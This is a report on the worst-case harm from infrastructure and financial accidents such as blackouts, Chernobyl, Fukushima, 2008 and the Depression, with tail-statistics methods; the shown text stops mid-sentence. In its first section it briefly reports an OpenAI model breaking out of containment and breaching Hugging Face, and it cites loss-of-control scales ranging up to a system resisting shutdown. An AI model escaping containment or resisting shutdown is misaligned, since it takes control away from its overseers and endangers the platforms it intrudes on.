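# Upper bounds on the harm from infrastructure and financial accidents

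## What counts as an accident, its harm and an upper bound

Large populations depend on power grids, nuclear reactors, financial markets and computer networks. When one of these systems fails by accident, the harm is usually local and brief, but a few failures have reached whole countries. Engineers, regulators and insurers have long asked how much worse an accident could get. The question now extends to artificial intelligence, because firms have begun to use AI agents in these systems. AI agents take actions, such as placing trades or changing settings, rather than only giving advice.

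Which accident so far was the worst depends on how harm is measured. On 31 July 2012 a collapse of the Indian grid left an estimated 620 million people without electricity. By the next morning the country's power minister had announced that supply was back everywhere, according to DW's *Power in India restored after worst blackout in history* (2012). Asia Society's *Why India Has Experienced the World's Largest Power Blackout* (2012) noted that there were no reported casualties. The explosion of a reactor at Chernobyl in 1986 drove out a few hundred thousand people over the following years, and the land around the plant is still closed forty years later. The blackout affected more than a thousand times as many people, but Chernobyl was far worse in deaths and duration.

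### Accidents, attacks and slow decline

In this report, an accident is large unintended harm from the failure of an engineered or financial system, whether the trigger is a fault, an error or the weather. Some official definitions are wider. The International Atomic Energy Agency's *Nuclear Safety and Security Glossary* includes any unintended event whose actual or potential consequences matter for safety, so a near miss can qualify. Fraunhofer, a German research organisation, has compared definitions from several sectors and countries, including a European railway standard that counts the loss of a service as harm even if nobody is hurt and an Argentine definition that requires a sudden onset. Both ideas apply here, so a blackout is harm in itself, and an accident must start suddenly, however long its effects last.

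An accident starts suddenly, unlike a slow decline. In *Systemic Risks of Interacting AI*, Darius, Hoppe and Aleksandrov (2025) similarly distinguish a sudden blackout from the gradual polarisation they attribute to social media.

Accidents differ from attacks in intent. This report leaves out attacks because an attacker can pick the worst moment and the weakest part, then work against the people trying to fix it, so an upper bound that holds for storms and faults may fail for attacks. Gruetzemacher (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, uses the same reasoning to divide cases in which AI systems escape human control. The accidental kind stops once somebody breaks the connections that drive it, while the adversarial kind adapts. This distinction helps classify an awkward case mentioned in Axios' *These 5 AI risks have the highest potential for catastrophe*, in which an OpenAI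 model broke out of its containment and breached Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Such cases fit better with attacks, because the platform faced an intruder even if no person wanted the breach.

Two cases are harder to classify. The first is a storm that wrecks a neglected grid. Hurricane Maria crossed Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 with winds of 155 miles per hour and cut power to the entire island. Underinvestment and poor maintenance had already left the grid in bad condition, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Puerto Rico and Electric Power Restoration from Hurricane Maria* (2017), and the public utility that owned it owed about $9 billion. Reconnecting every customer took 328 days, Good Morning America reported. Under the definition this is an accident, though one could also call it a natural disaster or the last stage of a long decline. Only the harm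 that came through the grid counts, which includes a clinic losing electricity but not the wind tearing off a roof.

It is less clear how much of that harm to blame on neglect. Good Morning America quoted a consultants' report that described the utility's system as "running on fumes". But the Congressional Research Service pointed out that some utilities that had strengthened their coastal equipment had built it for a Category 3 hurricane. Maria was a Category 4. A well-maintained grid would probably also have lost many lines but got them back sooner.

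Zwetsloot and Dafoe (2019), in *Thinking About Risks From AI*, object to sorting harm into accidents and misuse. They argue that these categories focus attention on the last step in a causal chain, when it may be more useful to ask which earlier conditions made the harm likely. Their example is the Uber test car that killed a pedestrian in 2018. Its sensors had detected the victim in time, but engineers under pressure to impress a new chief executive had switched off the emergency brake. Their point about causes is sound and fits Puerto Rico's debts well, but it does not require a separate class of event. Debt and deferred maintenance made the accident larger, so an upper bound on harm needs to take them into account.

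The other hard case is a bank run, in which every depositor may be acting sensibly. Diamond and Dybvig (1983) built the standard model in *Bank Runs, Deposit Insurance, and Liquidity*. A bank invests its depositors' money for the long term. Each unit grows to R if it stays invested, but returns only 1 if the bank has to sell early. The bank nevertheless promises r, slightly more than 1, to anyone who withdraws early. If depositors withdraw a fraction f of deposits early, each remaining unit is worth R(1 − rf)/(1 − f) at the end.

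Suppose R is 1.5 and r is 1.1. If a quarter of depositors need their money early, the rest get 1.45 by waiting and have no reason to withdraw early. If they expect four-fifths of depositors to withdraw, waiting pays only 0.9, while withdrawing pays 1.1 to those who do so before the money runs out. So they run, and their expectation comes true. The bank fails even though its loans are sound, and productive investment stops as it calls them in. This is an accident even though nobody made a mistake and no part broke, because nobody intended the harm and the arrangement itself failed. Setting r at 1 would prevent runs, but depositors would then do no better than if they held the investments themselves.

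The 2008 financial crisis belongs in the same class. In a speech that Chicago Booth quotes, Ben Bernanke, then chairman of the US Federal Reserve, said the events of that autumn had features of a classic panic. He described such a panic as a general run by providers of short-term funding.

### Measures of severity

Severity is the size of the harm on a stated measure, and every measure leaves something out. A count of deaths is hardest to dispute when the deaths are direct, but it misses most of the harm from a blackout or a financial crisis. Counts of indirect deaths depend heavily on who does the counting. A count of people affected leaves out how long they suffered and what they had before. One-third of Indian households had no electricity before the blackout, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *World's biggest blackout*, so the 620 million people in the blackout area must include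 many who lost nothing directly.

Person-hours without service account for duration, and they can reverse a ranking. Eight hours without power for 620 million people comes to about 5 billion person-hours. Puerto Rico had only 3.5 million people, but its outage comes to about 7 billion person-hours if the average wait for power was a quarter of the 328 days. These figures are rough. The measure also treats one hour without power for a thousand people as equal to a thousand hours for one person, although the long outage is much worse once the food has spoiled and the backup generator has run out of fuel.

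Measuring harm in money allows a reactor accident to be compared with a stock market crash, but it counts losses in rich places more heavily than losses in poor ones. It can also lead readers to confuse paper wealth with real output, although a fall in share prices destroys no factories. Dividing the loss by the economy's annual output makes losses in small and large economies comparable, but the ruin of one region may barely show in the figure for a large country.

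Whether an accident counts as a catastrophe depends heavily on how harm is measured. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 AI specialists in late 2025. For each of 24 risks from AI, specialists in that risk spread 100 points across five levels of harm to show how likely each level was over the next five years. The top level, "catastrophic", meant more than 1 million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses. On average, the panel gave 18 of the 24 risks at least a 10% chance of reaching that level if companies and governments carried on as they were. With practical countermeasures, it still gave every risk at least a 5% chance.

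The Fukushima reactor accident of 2011 and the financial crisis of 2008 were both catastrophes by the money threshold, but neither came near the threshold of a million direct deaths. Japan's government has put the cost of Fukushima above 20 trillion yen, which is well over $100 billion, and the financial crisis cost the world trillions of dollars in lost output. Fukushima's death toll, nearly all of it from the evacuation, was several hundred times below the threshold. The financial crisis killed nobody directly, and estimates of the deaths it caused through poverty, suicide and lost medical care vary widely.

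The scale has other oddities, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge some of them. A loss of $50 billion falls in a gap between two levels, because the team raised the top threshold from $10 billion after pilot testing and left the level below unchanged. The scale also lists "multiple countries without power" as an example of a catastrophic infrastructure failure. The April 2025 blackout in Spain and Portugal would fit that wording, although it lasted less than a day. The Indian blackout affected roughly ten times as many people but would not fit, because it was confined to one country.

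The panel's percentages are for harms far smaller than collapse. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000 worldwide, and $100 billion is about a thousandth of a year's world output. Saeri and colleagues report that forecasting tournaments put the chance of at least 800 million deaths by 2030 between 0.01% and 0.35%. Their 24 risks also mix accidents with deliberate misuse and slow social change. The survey's numbers are therefore consistent with a low upper bound on the harm from accidents.

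Researchers have also proposed scales for loss of control over AI, meaning cases where an AI system operates outside anyone's control. *Signals in the Noise* (2026) treats this as a matter of degree, from a chatbot that evades a safeguard to a superintelligent system that resists shutdown. Gruetzemacher divides cases by whether regaining control would be extremely costly or impossible, and adds three severity classes based on the response required. For accidental cases, the responses range from automatic kill switches in the lowest class to shutdowns across several countries in the highest.

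Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), at the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, assess loss of control on two axes, severity and persistence. Severity combines how many people are affected with how badly. Persistence is how hard the harm is to stop while it unfolds. The team reviewed 130 works, found 12 scenarios concrete enough to price, and used the results to distinguish three degrees of lost control: "deviation", which is fairly easy to contain; "bounded" loss, which is very damaging but can still be contained; and "strict" loss, which is permanent and total, as in human extinction.

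Two axes are better than one because they could in principle distinguish the Indian blackout from Chernobyl. But the team used the same estimate of economic cost for a scenario's persistence and its severity, so every scenario lands on the diagonal. The scale is also logarithmic, with a score equal to 100 × log₁₀(cost in dollars) / log₁₀(5.5 × 10¹⁴), which puts 100 at $550 trillion. By that formula the survey's $100 billion scores about 75, although it is 5,500 times smaller than the top value. Persistence, as Stix and colleagues define it, covers stopping a chain of failures in progress but not restoring what has already failed, which for a power grid can take most of a year.

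### Three things that people call an upper bound

The record is the most severe accident so far on a given measure. It shows only that the true maximum is at least that high, but people often plan as if the record were the worst case.

Statisticians estimate a different upper bound by fitting a curve to the sizes of past accidents and finding the size at which the probability reaches zero. Some curves, including many with heavy tails, never reach zero and so give no upper bound. When there is one, the estimate can change sharply after a single new accident. The method also assumes that future accidents will come from the same process as past ones.

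An upper bound in the strict sense is a severity that no accident of a given kind can exceed. Justifying one requires a limit, meaning a mechanism that prevents anything more severe. For example, a reactor cannot release more radioactive material than it holds, regardless of how much past accidents released. Each limit applies to a specific measure of severity, so a cap on the radioactive material released does not cap the cost of the evacuation.

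The top level of a rating scale is not an upper bound on harm. The international scale for nuclear events has seven levels, each ten times more severe than the one below, according to Energy Encyclopedia's *INES (International nuclear and radiological event scale)*. Chernobyl and Fukushima are both rated level 7, although Chernobyl released several times as much radioactive material. An accident ten times worse than Chernobyl would also be rated level 7.

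### The bounding argument

The following steps reconstruct the argument that the harm from accidents has a reassuringly low upper bound. They are listed separately because any one of them could be wrong even if the others are right.

1. No accident in a grid, a reactor, a financial market or a computer network has come near to ending a civilisation.
2. Physical limits, institutions and repair explain this, and luck does not.
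3. Those limits will hold.
4. AI agents leave them in place.

Such accidents will therefore do far less harm than a permanent collapse, in which the industry and institutions that keep a large population alive are lost and never recover.

Premise 1 is a historical claim that can be tested against the largest accidents so far. It is weaker evidence than it looks, because nobody would be left to record an accident that had ended civilisation everywhere. The argument depends mostly on Premise 2. The statistics of past accidents are relevant to the part about luck, since we would also expect a short run of survivable accidents if very bad ones were merely rare. The sections on physical limits, rescue by governments and central banks, and repair then cover whether each mechanism is strong enough to explain why past accidents were survivable.

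Premise 3 could be false even without AI. A government deep in debt can promise less to its banks, and repair crews who can restore one system may be unable to do so when the power, telephones and payment networks are all down together. Those three sections also cover how durable each limit is, and the one on combined failures covers this repair problem.

The two sections on AI agents, one on finance and one on grids and networks, cover premise 4. Darius and colleagues in effect deny it, writing that a mistake in a decentralised, AI-run grid could bring a "complete halt of a functioning society". This is an illustration in their introduction, and they don't estimate how long the halt would last. The length is what matters, because even a huge outage can be brief. In 2012, 620 million Indians lost power and had it back the next morning. For a halt to become a collapse, AI agents would have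 to prevent repairs as well as cause the failure.

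## The largest accidents so far

The first premise of the bounding argument is that no accident in these systems has come near to ending a civilisation. Testing it means finding the largest accident on each measure. Several of these records are much less certain than they appear from the figures people usually quote. The table lists the leading cases, with a dam failure for comparison.

| System | Measure | Most severe accident | Estimate |
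|---|---|---|---|
| Grid | People affected | India, 31 July 2012 | About 620 million |
| Grid | Customer-hours lost | Philippines, Typhoon Haiyan, 2013 | About 6.1 billion |
| Reactor | Deaths | Chernobyl, 1986 | About 50 confirmed by 2005; most projections 4,000 to 60,000 |
| Reactor | Cost | Chernobyl, or Fukushima by some counts | $15 billion to $700 billion for Chernobyl |
| Finance | Lost output | Great Depression, United States | Two to three years' output |
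| Network | Cost | CrowdStrike fault, 2024 | More than $5 billion |
| Dam | Deaths | Banqiao, China, 1975 | 26,000 to 230,000 |

### Power grids

The Indian blackout affected far more people than any other. According to Surf Wiki's *List of major power outages*, the next largest were also in South Asia, affecting 244 million people in Pakistan in January 2023 and 230 million in northern India in January 2001. The Pakistani figure is 99% of the country's population, so like the figure for the largest Indian blackout, it must include people who had no electricity connection. The blackout in Spain and Portugal in April 2025 was Europe's most severe in more than twenty years, but it affected only 55 to 60 million people.

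Ranking blackouts by hours lost gives a quite different order. Rhodium Group, an economic research firm, compared them by customer-hours lost, where a customer is one connection and may be a whole household. Typhoon Haiyan, which struck the Philippines in 2013, ranked first with 6.1 billion. Hurricane Maria ranked second. CNN's *Puerto Rico's power outage is now the second-largest blackout on record* (2018) reported that Puerto Rico had lost 3.4 billion customer-hours by April 2018, when some customers were still without power. Typhoon Bopha, which hit the Philippines in 2012, followed with 3.2 billion. Cyclone Sidr cut off 75 million people in Bangladesh in 2007, but their power came back much sooner, so the total was less than half of Maria's. Rhodium Group acknowledged that poor data could have hidden other large blackouts.

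The Indonesian province of Aceh may now belong on this list. Floods and landslides wrecked its grid in late November 2025, and Surf Wiki ranks the outage second in the world with 4.8 billion hours. It cites no source for the figure, which almost exactly equals Aceh's 5.6 million people multiplied by the number of hours in 36 days. That calculation would assume that everybody was without power for the whole period, and it would count people, whereas the figures for Haiyan and Maria count connections. If an average connection in Aceh serves three or four people, the outage totaled at most 1.6 billion customer-hours, about half of Maria's total.

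The damage in Aceh lasted until at least June 2026, when the state utility was still restoring a 150-kilovolt line into the province, according to Sumut Pos' *Rusak Akibat Bencana Hidrometeorologi, PLN Percepat Pemulihan SUTT 150 kV Pangkalan Brandan–Langsa* (2026). Homes may still have had power during the repairs, because electricity can often arrive by another route or over temporary towers.

Counting people rather than customers for every blackout changes the order again. Maria's 3.4 billion customer-hours come to nearly 8 billion person-hours, since Puerto Rico had a little over two people per connection. India's 31 July blackout comes to about 5 billion. A separate collapse the day before cut off more than 400 million Indians for up to 13.5 hours, so the two together could reach 10 billion and overtake Maria, though that figure is generous because power returned in stages. Haiyan probably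 still leads, with more than 24 billion person-hours if there were four people per connection.

Blackouts have killed few people relative to the number they affect. The 2003 blackout in the north-eastern United States and Canada affected 55 million people and killed almost 100. In February 2021 a winter storm shut down much of the Texas power supply, and the state attributed 246 deaths to the storm, most of them from cold. Economists at the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas estimated the storm's cost at $80 billion to $130 billion. That may make it the most expensive grid failure so far, although the total includes burst pipes and other damage that the cold would have caused even without the blackout.

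Hurricane Maria was deadlier, with an estimated 2,975 excess deaths in Puerto Rico over about six months, according to researchers at George Washington University. A Harvard-led household survey estimated 4,645, with a confidence interval of 793 to 8,498. Both estimates include deaths from all the hurricane's effects, and nobody has separated out those caused by the loss of power. The Harvard interviews suggest that power loss caused many deaths, since families blamed about a third of all deaths on delayed or interrupted medical care.

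### Deaths from reactor accidents

Two workers died on the night of the Chernobyl explosion, and 28 firefighters and plant staff died of acute radiation syndrome within about four months. Doctors confirmed the syndrome in 134 people, 19 more of whom died over the next two decades, some from causes with no clear link to radiation. By 2005 thyroid cancer had also killed about 15 people who were children or teenagers during the accident, most of whom had drunk milk contaminated with radioactive iodine. United Nations agencies therefore said they could attribute about 50 deaths to radiation.

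Our World in Data's *Nuclear Energy* uses a figure of 433, which allows for many more thyroid cancers than doctors had confirmed by 2005. Larger tolls are projections of cancers that nobody can identify individually. Most use the linear no-threshold model, which assumes that the risk of cancer is proportional to dose, however small the dose. The expected number of deaths is then

deaths = collective dose × risk per sievert

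where the collective dose is the sum of everybody's individual doses and the usual risk of fatal cancer is about 5% per sievert. Suppose that 500 million Europeans each received half a millisievert, which is less than three months of natural background radiation. The collective dose would be 250,000 person-sieverts and the model would predict 12,500 deaths. If doses that small do no harm, the correct number is zero.

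Projections of deaths from Chernobyl depend heavily on how far from the plant the count extends. In 2005 the Chernobyl Forum, a group of UN agencies and the governments of Belarus, Russia and Ukraine, projected up to 4,000 deaths among the 600,000 most exposed people, who were clean-up workers, evacuees and residents of the most contaminated districts. The World Health Organization reached about 9,000 by adding several million people in less contaminated parts of the three countries. Elisabeth Cardis and colleagues (2006) projected 16,000 deaths across Europe up to 2065, with a range of 6,700 to 38,000. Ian Fairlie and David Sumner (2006) started from a worldwide collective dose of 600,000 person-sieverts, which gives 30,000 deaths at the usual risk per sievert and 60,000 at double that risk.

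None of these numbers can be checked against death records, because the number of ordinary cancer deaths varies by far more than the predicted increase. The UN's scientific committee on radiation has declined to project deaths at low doses for this reason. The linear model is still a reasonable basis for planning, and decent evidence supports it at moderate doses. A toll in the thousands or low tens of thousands therefore seems more likely than one near 50.

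Alexey Yablokov and two colleagues used a different method and estimated a far higher toll, 985,000 deaths by 2004. They compared death rates in more and less contaminated regions, attributed the difference to radiation, and extended the result to other countries. But the Soviet Union collapsed five years after the accident, and poverty, heavy drinking and failing hospitals raised death rates unevenly across the region. The comparison adjusted poorly for these causes, so it could not separate their effects from those of radiation. The estimate also implies a risk per sievert far above anything observed among the survivors of Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

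*Reassessing the safety of nuclear power* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2016) cites at least 573 early deaths from the Fukushima evacuation, while Our World in Data uses a total of 2,314. The total grew as Japanese authorities certified more deaths among elderly and sick people who had been moved in haste or had lived for years in temporary housing. Fukushima was about five times as deadly as Chernobyl on Our World in Data's figures, but the comparison isn't very meaningful because nobody counted the deaths from Chernobyl's evacuation in the same way and the Chernobyl figure of 433 excludes most of the projected cancers.

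### The cost of Chernobyl and Fukushima

Estimates of Chernobyl's cost differ by a factor of nearly fifty. *The Financial Costs of the Chernobyl Nuclear Power Plant Disaster* (Samet and Seo, 2016) collected 20 reports and found that many explained their methods poorly. An early Soviet figure of about $15 billion covered the lost reactor, relocation, medical care, decontamination and replacement electricity. Belarus later estimated its own damage at $235 billion over thirty years, and Ukraine put its losses at $198 billion over twenty-five. Samet and Seo scaled the Ukrainian figure up to thirty years and got about $240 billion. They then assumed that Russia, which had roughly as many exposed people as each of the other two, had lost as much, which brought the total for the three countries to around $700 billion.

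The most expensive reactor accident is either Fukushima or Chernobyl, depending on the estimate. A preprint of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (Wheatley, Sovacool and Sornette, 2015) listed Fukushima at $166 billion and Chernobyl at $32 billion. *Statistically assessing of the risks of commercial nuclear energy*, by the same researchers, repeated the $32 billion figure for Chernobyl in March 2016. That September, the University of Sussex announced their final results in *Risk of another Chernobyl or Fukushima type accident plausible, experts say* (Hakner, 2016), which put Chernobyl at $259 billion and Fukushima still at $166 billion, for a total of $425 billion. The journal version of *Of Disasters and Dragon Kings* (2017) puts the two together at nearly five times the cost of the other 173 accidents in the data.

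The estimate of Chernobyl's cost rose from $32 billion in the preprint to $259 billion later, almost certainly because the source for economic damage changed. Wheatley and colleagues add $6 million for each death, so the 4,000 deaths that the Chernobyl Forum projected would account for $24 billion. An earlier paper by Sovacool had put the property damage at $6.7 billion, or nearly $8 billion at 2013 prices, which brings the total to the preprint's $32 billion. Replacing that property damage with Belarus's figure of $235 billion gives the later $259 billion. This explanation is an inference from the arithmetic, but both sums match to the nearest billion.

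The revision improved on the $8 billion figure for property damage, which leaves out most of the costs of resettling people, treating them and abandoning their land. But the Belarusian estimate it relies on is weak. That estimate first appeared in the 1990s as a projection to 2015, and one breakdown assigned $192 billion of it to extra spending on coping with the accident. Actual spending between 1991 and 2003 was only $13 billion, according to another report in Samet and Seo's review. A different breakdown includes $86 billion for the "social protection" of citizens. Economists would treat much of that as a transfer from taxpayers to victims, as Samet and Seo point out for compensation in general. On the other hand, the $259 billion appears to leave out economic damage in Ukraine and Russia.

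A critic of the preprint put the cost of Chernobyl at $500 billion or more, using official estimates from the three countries, in a response published by the Russian political party Yabloko. That figure is more plausible than $32 billion as a measure of total losses, but Fukushima probably required more actual spending. The outlays that Samet and Seo list for Chernobyl come to less than $100 billion, although wages and property prices were much lower in the Soviet Union than in Japan.

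Fukushima's cost is also uncertain. The Japanese government raised its estimate to 23.4 trillion yen in 2023. In 2019, the Japan Center for Economic Research, a private institute, had estimated 35 trillion to 81 trillion yen, depending mainly on how the country dealt with the wrecked reactors and the contaminated water. Japan also shut down its other reactors, and replacing their output cost about 10 trillion yen, or $100 billion, over three years, according to the National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014). That belongs in the total only if one attributes it to the accident rather than to the political decision that followed. The same report describes a French government institute's estimate for a similar accident in France, in which damage to the country's image, including lost food exports, accounts for €166 billion.

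### The 2008 crisis and the Great Depression

Measuring the cost of a financial crisis requires estimating how the economy would have grown without it. *How Bad Was It?* (Atkinson, Luttrell and Rosenblum, 2013), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, compares actual and forecast US output from 2008 to 2023 with three possible trends. The first continues the earlier growth in output per person. The second continues the earlier growth in output per working-age adult, which allows for an ageing population. The third is an official estimate of what the economy could sustainably produce, adjusted to remove the effects of the recession.

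The gap was 40% to 90% of one year's output, or $6 trillion to $14 trillion, assuming that output returned to its trend by 2023. If growth stayed at 2% to 3% a year, as forecasters expected, the loss would be 65% to 165% of one year's output. Growth averaged about 2.4% from 2013 to 2019, so the higher range fits later events better if the assumed trends were right.

That proviso matters because errors in the trend accumulate. If the assumed trend is too steep by half a percentage point a year, it overstates the gap by 0.5% of output after one year and 7.5% after fifteen. Over the fifteen years, these errors add up to 60% of a year's output, more than the width of the 40% to 90% range. By 2023 the steepest of the Dallas team's three trends was 11.9% above the lowest.

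Oil prices reached a record in 2008, and the Dallas team's model suggested that they would have caused a small recession even without a financial crisis. The lower estimates leave out that part of the loss.

The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, instead reviewed studies of earlier crises. According to Atkinson and colleagues, it concluded that the loss was probably between a few trillion dollars and more than $10 trillion. The campaign group Better Markets estimated $12.8 trillion, but included output that the government's rescue had saved. Atkinson and colleagues reasonably object that this output was never lost and so should not count as a cost of the crisis.

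Turner and Ollivaud, economists at the OECD, think that extending the old trend in GDP greatly exaggerates the damage. Cheap credit and rising house prices had lifted output before 2008 to a level that could not last. Extending the old GDP trend gives a loss of more than 10% of GDP in 2018 across the OECD's mostly rich member countries. Extending the trend in potential output, the output an economy can sustain, gives a loss of only 2% to 3%. For the 19 member countries that had a banking crisis, the median loss by the second method was about 6%.

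These percentages are gaps in a single year, whereas the Dallas figures add up the gaps over sixteen years. A 6% gap that lasted ten years would cost 60% of a year's output, so the two approaches can agree more closely than they seem to. Turner and Ollivaud's objection to the old trend is persuasive because productivity growth had begun to slow before the crisis. But potential output is also an estimate, and economists later revise it. A cautious estimate is that the crisis cost the United States at least several months of output, and possibly more than a year's worth.

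The Great Recession's effect on deaths is even harder to estimate. Aaron Reeves and colleagues (2014) linked the recession to at least 10,000 additional suicides in Europe and North America. Mahiben Maruthappu and colleagues (2016) associated it with about 260,000 additional cancer deaths in OECD countries, which they connected with unemployment and cuts in health spending. Jed Friedman and Norbert Schady (2013) estimated that falling incomes killed between 28,000 and 50,000 infants in sub-Saharan Africa in 2009.

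Other evidence suggests that the crisis reduced deaths in the United States. Amy Finkelstein and colleagues (2024) compared parts of the country where unemployment rose by different amounts, and found that death rates fell most where it rose most. They concluded that the recession cut annual US mortality by 2.3%, or very roughly 55,000 deaths a year. Cleaner air explained more than a third of the effect. This design is stronger than the comparison of national trends that produced the cancer figure. But the result is for a rich country, and a fall in income is much more dangerous for a family that can barely afford food. The crisis could have lengthened lives in America while killing infants in Africa, and it is not known whether it raised or lowered the total number of deaths worldwide.

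The Great Depression did much more economic damage. US output fell by about 26% between 1929 and 1933, compared with about 4% in the recession of 2007 to 2009. Unemployment reached roughly 25%, and about 9,000 American banks failed. World output fell by perhaps 15%, against about 1% in 2009. If US output would otherwise have grown by 2% a year from 1929, the national accounts imply a total loss by 1941 of about two years' output, or nearly three years' output if it would have grown by 3% a year.

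The Depression counts as an accident because the stock market crash and the bank runs were sudden and nobody intended the harm. A decade of bad policy made the harm larger, just as neglect made Puerto Rico's blackout longer. The Depression is therefore a better candidate than the 2008 crisis for the largest financial accident, and treating 2008 as the worst case understates the record by a factor of two or more.

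The Depression did not produce a matching rise in deaths in the United States. José Tapia Granados and Ana Diez Roux (2009) found that American life expectancy increased by several years between 1929 and 1933, although suicides rose. The Depression's worst consequences may have been political. Sebastian Doerr and colleagues (2022) showed that after a large German bank failed in 1931, support for the Nazi party grew more in towns whose firms had depended on that bank. This report excludes deaths from the war that followed because the war was deliberate. But an upper bound on the economic loss from a banking crisis may not cover the harm that results from how voters and governments respond.

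### Computer and telephone networks

The most expensive accident in a computer network happened on 19 July 2024, when the security company CrowdStrike sent its customers a faulty update that crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers. Airlines cancelled thousands of flights, and hospitals postponed operations. The insurer Parametrix estimated direct losses of $5.4 billion for the largest US companies, excluding Microsoft. Even if the worldwide cost was several times higher, it was far below the cost of Chernobyl or Fukushima and less than a hundredth of the cost of the 2008 crisis. The NotPetya malware, which did about $10 billion of damage in 2017, is not counted here because it was an attack.

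Some network failures have affected far more people. In October 2021, a configuration error took Facebook, Instagram and WhatsApp offline for about six hours. Multiplying that time by the company's some 3.5 billion monthly users gives a crude total of 21 billion user-hours, more than twice the total for both Indian blackouts. Hardly anybody would call the outage more severe, though, because most users weren't trying to log on at any given moment, and they could telephone or send an email instead.

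Telephone outages can do more harm, because people may be unable to call an ambulance. A fault at the Japanese carrier KDDI in July 2022 disrupted service for more than 30 million people over about 61 hours. A failure at the Canadian carrier Rogers the same month cut off more than 12 million customers for most of a day and stopped card payments across the country. Officials in Australia linked three deaths to a fault at Optus in September 2025 that blocked emergency calls. These tolls are low, but since most of these accidents, companies have moved more of their work onto shared software and cloud services. The record for networks covers a short period and a system that is still growing, so it is weaker evidence of an upper bound than a century of bank failures.

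### Deadlier accidents in dams and chemical plants

The deadliest accidents in engineered systems have been dam failures, rather than failures of grids, reactors, markets or networks. In August 1975, a typhoon dropped about a metre of rain on the Chinese province of Henan in three days. The Banqiao dam gave way at night, and the flood and the storm destroyed 61 other dams. The official count of people who drowned is about 26,000. The usual estimate is 171,000 when it includes deaths from hunger and disease while water covered the region, and some estimates reach 230,000. China kept the disaster secret for years, so all these figures are uncertain. Our World in Data notes that Banqiao alone accounts for nearly all of hydropower's death rate since 1965.

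About 40 tonnes of methyl isocyanate, a toxic gas, escaped from a tank at Union Carbide's pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, on the night of 2 December 1984. The state government confirmed 3,787 deaths, and later official counts passed 5,000. Estimates that include later deaths from lung damage and other injuries range from 15,000 to 25,000, and more than 500,000 people reported injuries. Union Carbide said a saboteur let water into the tank, which would make Bhopal an attack rather than an accident. Indian investigators said the water entered through badly maintained pipes. The plant's refrigeration and gas-cleaning equipment was out of use at the time, so even if there was a saboteur, neglect of safety equipment caused much of the toll.

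Both accidents show that failures of other engineered systems can be much deadlier than failures of grids and networks. An accident can kill tens of thousands of people in a few hours if it releases enough water or poison near their homes. But even the highest estimate of deaths from Banqiao is about one in 18,000 of the world's population at the time, and China's government and economy carried on. No accident so far has been both as widespread as a financial crisis and as deadly as a dam failure. The flood stayed in its river basin and the gas stayed around one city, while the blackouts and crises that affected hundreds of millions of people killed few of them directly.

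## What past accidents reveal about the worst possible one

The worst possible accident is at least as bad as the worst on record. How much worse it could be depends on how quickly accidents become rarer as they get larger. If all accidents come from the same process, each is equally likely to be the largest, so after 99 accidents the next one has a 1% chance of setting a new record. This chance is the same for any distribution of accident sizes, but the distribution affects how far a new record is likely to exceed the old one.

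### Power laws and the next record

Statisticians often fit a power law, also called a Pareto distribution, to accidents above some threshold u:

P(X > x) = (x/u)^(−α)

Here X is the severity of an accident and α is the tail exponent. Accidents ten times as large are ten times as rare when α = 1 and a hundred times as rare when α = 2. On a graph with logarithmic axes, the curve is a straight line with slope −α.

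Suppose the record is m. If an accident exceeds m, the chance that it is at least twice as large as m is

P(X > 2m) / P(X > m) = 2^(−α)

If accident sizes follow a power law with tail exponent α, the chance that a new record is at least k times the old one is k^−α, however large the old record is. For the number of customers cut off in North American blackouts, Aaron Clauset and colleagues estimated α at 1.3, which gives a 41% chance that a new record is at least double the old one and a 5% chance that it is at least ten times as large. For the cost of nuclear accidents, α is about 0.55, which raises those chances to 68% and 28%. Under an exponential distribution, the chance would depend on the size of the old record. If that record were ten times the average accident, the chance that a new record would be at least double it would be about 1 in 22,000.

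Engineers who plan for twice the worst accident so far may be leaving little margin. If accident sizes follow a power law with a tail exponent α above 1, a new record is on average α/(α − 1) times the old one, or 4.3 times at α = 1.3. When α is 1 or less, the average is infinite. The average of past accidents then never settles, because occasionally a new accident outweighs most of the earlier ones combined. In the 2015 data of Wheatley and colleagues, Fukushima accounts for nearly 60% of the cost of all 174 nuclear accidents.

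The usual estimate of α, the Hill estimator, is one divided by the average of ln(x/u) over all accidents whose severity x exceeds the threshold u. Its standard error is roughly α/√n for n such accidents. Taking logarithms reduces the influence of the largest accidents, so a few dozen accidents can give a fairly good estimate of α even when they can't give a good estimate of average severity.

### Curves with and without an end point

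A power law never reaches zero, so anyone who fits one has already assumed that there is no upper bound. The generalised Pareto distribution leaves the question open. Chen and Wang (2024), in *Infinite-mean models in risk management*, give its formula, which for the amount x by which an accident exceeds a threshold is

P(excess > x) = (1 + ξx/β)^(−1/ξ)

The parameter β sets the scale and ξ, the shape parameter, decides what happens in the tail:

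- If ξ is positive, the tail is a power law with α = 1/ξ, and the mean is infinite once ξ reaches 1.
- If ξ is zero, the curve is exponential.
- If ξ is negative, the probability reaches zero at x = −β/ξ, and no accident can exceed the threshold by more than that.

If β is $1 billion and ξ is −0.1, for example, the end point is $10 billion above the threshold. Statisticians use this curve because of a theorem by Pickands, Balkema and de Haan, which shows that for a very wide class of distributions, the excesses over a high enough threshold approximately follow a generalised Pareto curve. They can therefore study the tail without knowing the rest of the distribution.

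An end point estimated this way is sensitive to small errors in ξ, because it depends on 1/ξ. With a hundred accidents above the threshold and ξ near zero, the standard error of ξ is about 0.1. An estimate of −0.05 would put the end point at 20β, but the 95% confidence interval would run from about 4β to no end point at all. For nuclear costs and most blackout data, the estimates of ξ are between about 0.7 and 1.8, so the fitted curves have no end point.

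### A remote ceiling and the shadow mean

Real losses have a ceiling. A blackout, for example, cannot cut off more people than the grid serves. Chen and Wang still defend models with an infinite mean, arguing that they often fit the data better and that imposing a cap can make the results depend on the cap chosen. Taleb and Cirillo (2015), in *On the shadow moments of apparently infinite-mean phenomena*, accept the ceiling and calculate what the mean would be if the ceiling were known.

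Suppose every loss falls between a minimum and a very high ceiling. All the losses so far are far below the ceiling, so they look just like losses from a power law without one.

First, transform each loss into

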